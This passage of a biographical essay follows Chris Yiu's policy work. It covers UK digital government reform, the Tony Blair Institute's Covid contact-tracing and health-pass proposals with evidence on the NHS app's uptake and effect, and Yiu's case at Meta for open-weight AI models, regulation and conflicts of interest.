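In January 2025, the British government published *A blueprint for modern digital government* and created something close to the central body. It merged the Government Digital Service with the Central Digital and Data Office, the government's AI incubator and the Geospatial Commission, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. One cabinet minister now oversees both technology policy and the central digital service, as Bennett and Yiu had proposed. The blueprint also called for public bodies to publish standard APIs. Departments remained, however, and kept their own data teams.

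The resemblance doesn't show that Yiu caused this. Bennett and Yiu had relied heavily on interviews with former leaders of the Government Digital Service, who had been arguing for years for a stronger centre.

Digital identity has been much more contentious. GOV.UK Verify, which Bennett and Yiu had criticised for confusing departments and attracting few users, closed in 2023. GOV.UK One Login replaced it for signing in to government services, and in January 2025 ministers announced a phone wallet for official documents such as driving licences. The institute had kept campaigning for digital identity, and Computer Weekly's *Blair and Hague call for a remade strategic state* reported that Blair and William Hague, the former Conservative leader, called it the "cornerstone" of a modern public sector.

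In September 2025 the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, announced a digital ID that people would keep on their phones and would need to prove their right to work. Nearly three million people signed a petition against it. In January 2026 the government had to drop that requirement, and with it the compulsion that Bennett and Yiu had wanted in order to secure wide use. It still planned to make right-to-work checks digital, but workers would be able to use other documents.

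### A Price Worth Paying

Covid-19 made the question of privacy more urgent. In April 2020 the Tony Blair Institute's *A Price Worth Paying* set out three options for governments: keep the economy open and see hospitals overwhelmed, lock the country down and wreck the economy, or accept much more surveillance, using technology to find infected people and warn those they had met. The institute thought the third option was the least bad.

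The institute did not name the paper's author. Yiu was then its executive director for technology and public policy, and spoke for it in public. FIPP's article *Tony Blair Institute* attributes to Yiu a passage that also appears in the paper, so Yiu clearly supported the argument, though this does not establish who wrote the paper.

The paper recommended a contact-tracing app, which was the least intrusive part of its plan. The institute preferred a design in which phones exchange anonymous codes over Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal. Each phone would record which others had been nearby, but not where. Most of the extra surveillance would come from governments requiring phone companies, transport operators and logistics firms to hand over operational data, and technology platforms to share aggregated trends from searches, social media and fitness devices.

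The institute attached some fairly specific safeguards:

- People would choose whether to use the app, and governments could not make other services depend on it. Any compulsory scheme would need legislation.
- Governments would delete the data as early as they reasonably could, from 14 days for records of who had been near whom to six months for commercial data.
- Emergency measures would lapse unless actively renewed, and an independent body would oversee the use of data from the start.

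Civil liberties groups doubted that governments would give up such powers. In ITPro's *UK data think-tanks clash over the use of contact-tracing apps*, Sarah Clarke of the free-expression group Article 19 warned of "mission creep". She was criticising a government plan to let more public bodies see people's internet and phone records, not the institute's paper, but the worry applies to both. An expiry date protects people because ministers have to ask for more time, but it protects them less if frightened legislators keep agreeing. In *Mass coronavirus testing and tracing poses challenges for individual rights*, published two weeks before the institute's paper, Charles Clarke (2020), a home secretary under Blair, called for better legal protection of personal data.

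The three-way choice is also a problem in itself, because it suggests that a country can avoid the other two outcomes by giving up privacy. The institute admitted that it could not guarantee this, and England went back into lockdown in November 2020 and again in January 2021, with a tracing app in use both times.

### How well the NHS app worked

The institute estimated that the app could reach 65% of the population at best. It assumed that 80% of people had smartphones and that 80% of those phones would be compatible, which gives 64% before rounding. Experts believed at the time that an automated system needed to reach about 60% of the population to be fully effective.

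With 64% of the population owning a suitable phone, about 94% of those people would have to install the app and keep using it to reach 60% of the population. The institute said that good take-up should be "well within reach", but in Singapore only about one person in six had downloaded the official app in its first two weeks.

Britain first tested an app that stored data centrally, then abandoned it for Apple and Google's system, which the institute had favoured. The NHS COVID-19 app launched in England and Wales on 24 September 2020. By December it had been downloaded more than 21 million times, equivalent to about 56% of smartphone owners aged 16 and over, according to *Public Adoption of and Trust in the NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App*. Regular use was lower, at about 16.5 million people, or 28% of the population, according to a study by Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues published in *Nature*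 in 2021.

The shortfall is worse than it looks, because the app can only record a meeting if both people have it. If users were spread evenly, 60% uptake would cover 36% of meetings (0.6 × 0.6), while 28% uptake would cover only about 8%.

Even so, the app seems to have prevented many cases. According to SPS's summary of *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, Wymant and colleagues modelled how infections spread and estimated that the app averted 284,000 cases up to the end of December 2020. When they instead compared similar neighbouring areas with different uptake, the estimate was 594,000. The second estimate may include the effects of other differences between the areas, such as how careful people were, so the lower figure is safer.

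Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, extended the modelling to the app's whole first year. They estimated that it prevented about 1 million cases and 9,600 deaths. The estimate for deaths ranged from 4,600 to 13,000, depending mainly on how much people reduced their contacts after an alert. The numbers are uncertain because nobody could observe that reduction directly.

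The best evidence that the app itself made a difference comes from a change to its settings in late October 2020, which was not intended as a test. After its developers made the change, the app sent 2.9 times as many alerts for each infected user, and its estimated effect rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8.

The same study gives lower figures for use. After the developers fixed a fault in the data in December 2020, the count settled at about 13.5 million active users, or 23% of the population. It rose to 18 million in July 2021, after venues began to require visitors' details and the app offered an easy way to check in. However, the number with contact tracing switched on never passed 13.9 million. The institute had wanted people to join a collective effort to save lives, but the convenience of checking in at venues may have done more to increase use.

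The app sent about 7 million alerts in the year, or roughly seven for each case averted. Most people who got one never reported a positive test, yet until August 2021 the usual advice was to stay at home for days, which was a substantial burden. Newspapers called the surge of alerts in the summer of 2021 the "pingdemic", and use of the app then fell.

On balance, the institute was right to back the app but wrong about how many people would use it. The app also turned out not to need 60% uptake to help. The institute had already thought that low uptake was enough to help in Singapore.

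The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* in November 2026. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the report found that the apps were hard to use for people with little access to technology, and that people told to isolate got too little financial and practical help. The institute had anticipated the first problem. It had also pointed out that tracing achieves nothing unless people isolate, but none of its twelve recommendations was to pay people to isolate.

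### Immunity certificates and health passes

The Tony Blair Institute's technology team had raised the idea of digital "immunity passports" at the start of April in *Technology and the Response to Covid-19* (2020). *A Price Worth Paying* then recommended a secure digital credential to help governments lift restrictions selectively, for instance for people who had recovered and were presumed immune. Anyone without a smartphone would need a practical alternative. An unsigned article that the institute placed in the Telegraph, *Everyone Needs to Give Up a Little Privacy to Help Defeat Coronavirus* (2020), also proposed certifying immunity "in time".

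The caution about timing was sensible, because reliable antibody tests were not yet available at scale. The paper also acknowledged that people used to moving around freely would now face demands to prove their right to do so. Blair made the idea part of a broader case for digital identity, arguing in the BBC's *Coronavirus* that people would want an official record of any vaccination. Yiu's own part is less clear. Yiu ran the team that proposed the credential but is not named on any of these papers.

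England adopted a version of this slowly. The NHS COVID Pass, which showed a person's vaccination record or a recent negative test, came into use for foreign travel in May 2021. In September ministers dropped a plan to require it in nightclubs. They revived the plan as the Omicron variant spread, and from 15 December the pass was required for nightclubs and large events. Nearly 100 Conservative MPs voted against the requirement.

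The scheme met several of the institute's conditions. People could show a negative test instead of proof of vaccination, and the pass and contact tracing were in different apps, so people could use one without the other. The rules also had an expiry date, and ministers let them lapse in January 2022, after six weeks.

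## Yiu on artificial intelligence, at the institute and at Meta

Yiu's 2018 paper on large technology firms was mostly about the internet, but in it Yiu also called the future of AI "the biggest unknown in tech". Yiu's main worry about AI in the paper was that a few companies would control it. At Meta, Yiu has used the same worry to argue for releasing AI models openly.

### AI in Yiu's work before Meta

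In the 2018 Tony Blair Institute paper, Yiu wrote that only a few organisations could still meet the demands of training new deep-learning models, which learn patterns from huge numbers of examples. Yiu listed Google, Facebook and Amazon in the West and Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent in China. These firms also collected data from vast numbers of users, so Yiu thought an early lead might sustain itself.

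That was about half right. Training the best models is still very expensive, but the leaders have changed. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the American companies that keep their most advanced models closed, and DeepSeek and Moonshot as the Chinese challengers. Of these, only Google was on Yiu's list. Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so having billions of users did not give it a lasting lead.

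Yiu also warned that decisions made by deep-learning systems are hard to explain. A bank that refuses loans to everyone earning under £20,000 can tell applicants so. If it uses a deep-learning system instead, the refusal may depend on thousands of small statistical associations that nobody can put into words. In such cases, Yiu wrote, "there may be nothing meaningful to open up". This complicates Yiu's proposal, in the same paper, for a regulator that would rely heavily on audits and plain summaries.

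Yiu argued that China's different approach to rights and freedoms could let its firms speed up their research and take the lead, so the West had to lead in the core technology if it wanted to define its ethics and governance. He also wanted international agreement, because rules in one country have little effect if companies can deploy the technology from another. The two aims can conflict, since a government afraid of falling behind has a reason to delay the rules.

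At the time of a 2019 interview with the Internet Society, which did not touch on AI, Yiu was curating DeepIndex, a website cataloguing uses of AI. The Open Rights Group listed the site in a short biography of Yiu.

By 2020 the emphasis was on what AI could do for public services. Blair and Yiu wanted it to take on much of diagnosis, giving doctors and carers more time with patients, and to tutor students individually, alongside "a surge of investment in facilities and teachers". Yiu was warning about clumsy regulation of technology well before he joined Meta, and he and Blair proposed "charter sectors", such as telemedicine and urban transport, where innovators could work under new, light-touch rules instead of the existing ones.

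### The institute's AI reports and the £40 billion estimate

The institute's best-known work on AI came out around and after Yiu's departure in 2023 and should not be credited to Yiu. Blair and Hague put their names to the 2023 *A New National Purpose* reports. The second, published that June, was about AI and proposed a national laboratory called Sentinel to study and test the safety of advanced systems. *Governing in the Age of AI* (2024), by Alexander Iosad, David Railton and Tom Westgarth, argued for using AI throughout the public sector.

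The institute estimated in 2024 that AI could save the public sector £40 billion a year. Its researchers started from a database of the tasks that make up different jobs. There were far too many tasks for experts to assess, so they used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to estimate which ones AI could help with and how much time it would save. The estimated saving was about a fifth of public sector working time. If public sector wages are a round £200 billion a year, a fifth of that is £40 billion.

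Critics objected to the use of GPT-4. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the news site 404 Media that the researchers might as well have consulted a Magic 8 Ball. That objection has less force now in one respect, because AI systems have improved so much since 2024 that ratings from that year are more likely to understate than overstate what they can do. The inference from time saved to money saved is weaker. If a nurse saves an hour a day on paperwork, the hospital still pays the same salary. Patients may get better care, but the Treasury saves money only if the hospital employs fewer people or avoids hiring more.

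The government published its own figure in January 2025, in the *State of Digital Government Review*, which put unrealised savings and productivity benefits at more than £45 billion a year. That figure covers the gain from digitising the public sector as a whole, including moving services online and reducing fraud, so it does not confirm the institute's estimate. The two figures overlap, and adding them together would count some of the gains twice.

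The top of Yiu's 2012 range, £33 billion, is also roughly £45 billion in 2024 prices. Either most of those savings had still not been made twelve years later, or estimates of this kind tend to be about the same size whatever the technology.

### The case for open-weight models

Yiu was making Meta's case for open models within months of joining. Leonard (2023), in *Meta releases Llama 2 LLM, free for commercial use*, reported Yiu's remarks at a July 2023 event held by OpenUK, which campaigns for open technology. Yiu said that opening up models would spread control over AI and that outside scrutiny would ease some of the public's concerns. Yiu said openness also benefited Meta by helping it find flaws and develop products faster. Yiu thought some models should stay proprietary and that there should be "a healthy mix".

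Yiu made the argument most fully two years later, in a speech for Meta recorded in the Internet Governance Forum's *High Level Session 3 Sustainable digital growth* (2025). An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Yiu said developers benefit because they can adapt the model to their needs and keep their data on their own machines. A hospital, for example, could use one to summarise patients' notes without sending them to an outside company. Developers had downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times. Yiu thought the public benefited most, because open release would keep powerful technology from "solely sitting in the hands of a few large corporations".

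During the discussion, Nthati Moorosi, Lesotho's technology minister, described classes of 60 or more children with one teacher, and boys who miss school to herd livestock and struggle with lessons in English. She thought AI could help only if it worked in local languages. Yiu replied that people were already retraining Meta's models to reflect their own languages and dialects. A local team can adapt an open model itself, whereas a company selling access to a closed model may never find it worthwhile to serve a small language well.

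People have long disputed whether Llama is open at all. The Llama 2 licence barred developers from using the model to improve other AI models or in applications with more than 700 million monthly users. The second limit affects only a handful of giant companies, which are Meta's rivals. Amanda Brock, OpenUK's chief executive, was relaxed about this in 2023 and called the release "a fantastic step in the right direction". She later said Meta's licensing broke key principles of open source and created unnecessary difficulties for developers, according to Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash over open source AI claims*.

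The label may also matter in law. Willison (2025), in *Maybe Meta’s Llama claims to be open source*, examined a theory that Meta insists on the words "open source" because the EU's AI Act has special rules for open source models and does not require them to meet the software community's definition. That would give Meta a reason to care about the term, though it doesn't prove a motive. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) described the definition as still unresolved and noted a shift towards "open weight", the term Yiu used at the forum.

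Safety is a more serious objection. When Llama 2 came out, The Conversation asked whether criminals could use it for phishing, which means tricking people into giving away passwords. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for this, block the user and correct the fault, but it cannot do so for copies of a model whose weights it has published. Anyone with the skill can also train such a copy to stop refusing harmful requests.

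Yiu answers that more people looking at a model will find more of its flaws, which will make adoption safer. Outside researchers do find flaws, but their findings help to fix the next version while the old one stays in circulation. That risk is probably worth taking for a small translation model, but it is much harder to accept for a model that could help someone attack a power grid. Yiu's "healthy mix" allows in principle for some models to stay closed, but without a test for which ones should, the decision remains with the company that owns them.

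Meta had moved to mixing open and proprietary releases, and kept its most advanced model, Muse Spark, proprietary. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a group of small open models that run on a laptop, and said it planned to open Muse Spark 1.2 as well, as Nolan reported. This fits what Yiu said in 2023 about a mix, but it fits less well with the claim at the forum that open technology belongs "to the community". Developers can keep the models they have already downloaded, but they have no say in whether Meta releases the next one.

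### Regulation, growth and paying for data

Yiu ended the forum session by saying that AI was in its infancy and that governments should not let rules get so far ahead that they lose the benefits. Yiu discussed the same subject that December in the AI Ireland podcast episode *E223 ‘Balancing Innovation and Regulation in Europe’ with Meta’s Chris Yiu* (2025).

Other Meta executives have been blunter than Yiu. The Irish Times (2024) reported that Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs, warned that Europe could become a "museum continent" and asked what use there was in being first to regulate and last to innovate. In Meta's *Joel Kaplan on EU Regulation and Innovation* (2025), Clegg's successor, Joel Kaplan, called for the EU to change its "overbearing" approach. Both were setting out the company's position.

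Juha Heikkilä, who advises the European Commission on AI, replied at the forum that people will not adopt a technology they don't trust, and that the EU's rules intervene only where necessary. If he is right, some regulation helps growth. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who also founded a media company, answered Yiu directly. He said Meta could not put the good of the world first because it has to put its shareholders first, and that without rules, competition would push companies into building harmful products.

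Gordon-Levitt's point about competition is the best argument for binding rules. A company that delays a product for six months of safety testing may lose its customers to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer to test. A law that makes both wait removes the problem. Yiu accepted something close to this in the 2018 plan, which offered companies more freedom in return for more accountability. At the forum, Yiu spoke mainly about freedom for companies and did not name a rule that had gone too far.

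Gordon-Levitt also wanted AI companies to get permission from the people whose work they train on, and to pay them. Yiu did not take this up at the forum, but had discussed in the 2018 paper the related idea that users are unpaid workers because online services depend on their data. Yiu thought one person's data was worth close to nothing by itself because the value comes from pooling it. If a model earned £1 billion from the work of 100 million people, each person's share would be only £10, which supports Yiu, but the total would still be £1 billion, which supports Gordon-Levitt. Yiu's argument also applies better to clicks and searches than to a film or a novel. Some companies avoid the problem. In June 2026 Yiu shared a panel in Edinburgh with the head of Pleias, a start-up that trains small models only on permissively licensed data, according to the programme of SOOCon26 (2026).

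Yiu told the forum that AI could take administrative work off teachers and give every student the kind of personal support that only a few have had. Ishita Barua, a doctor and author who works on AI in medicine, worried about students who read summaries and let a model do their writing, because she learns what she thinks by writing it down. Both could be right about the same software, because an AI tutor is useful when it asks a student to try again but probably isn't when it hands over a finished essay.

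### Answering to Parliament

Yiu's job at Meta also covers the algorithms that choose and remove posts. In February 2025 MPs questioned Yiu about the riots of the previous summer, when false claims about the killer of three girls in Southport spread online. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Yiu said that Meta had removed 24,000 posts for violence and incitement and had 40,000 people working on safety. The number of removals is hard to judge without knowing how many such posts there were or how long they stayed up.

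The MP Paul Waugh asked about encryption, which stops Meta from reading messages on Facebook Messenger. He said that Meta's platforms had produced 85% of the 36 million reports of child sexual abuse that social media companies made in 2023, and that the National Crime Agency expected Meta's reports to fall by 80%. Yiu replied that encryption protects people's privacy and security, and that Meta could still act on users' reports and on suspicious patterns of behaviour. He had already opposed weakening encryption in 2018, before he worked at Meta.

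Yiu was less convincing on fact-checking. According to LBC's *Meta fact-checker cuts will allow spread of racist misinformation, MPs say*, he said Meta was replacing independent fact-checkers in the United States with notes written by users because of feedback that debate was being "suppressed". The committee pointed out that Meta had earlier told it fact-checking was a key part of its work against misinformation.

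That July the committee concluded that the Online Safety Act was already out of date and did not deal adequately with generative AI, which can produce convincing fake images and text cheaply. According to Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2025), the committee objected that the Act regulates particular technologies and types of content instead of principles or outcomes. Yiu had similarly preferred values to detailed rules in 2018.

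### Catastrophic risk and the question of interests

At the forum Yiu described artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed human abilities, and said that many of the important conversations with policymakers should be about it. Yiu did not discuss whether people might lose control of such systems or use them to cause mass deaths. Neither risk comes up in the 2020 essay or in the reported remarks on Llama 2. Clegg did address fears about AI and dismissed many of them as "largely nonsensical", but Yiu may not agree. The omission matters because these are the risks for which open weights are hardest to defend, and because the institute had argued in its 2023 report that AI safety was important enough to need a national laboratory.

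Yiu speaks for Meta and also sits on the board of the Tony Blair Institute. Both roles are public, and Air Street Press listed them in a profile before a 2025 AI conference. The institute advises governments to adopt AI, and Meta wants them to use its models. In July 2025 the UK government announced a fellowship to bring AI engineers into government, funded by a $1 million grant from Meta to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI.

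None of this shows that Yiu has influenced a report or a contract, and board members do not normally write a think tank's papers. The fellowship is for building open-source tools, which should be easier than closed products for departments to move to another company's model. But $1 million is a small sum for Meta, and engineers who spend a year building on Llama will know it better than they know competing models.

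Yiu has been fairly open about Meta's interest, saying at both the 2023 event and the 2025 forum that open models are good for the company. This helps readers judge the argument for open weights, but it doesn't address the overlap between Yiu's two roles. The institute could address that by saying whether Yiu takes part in board discussions of its work on AI and technology regulation.
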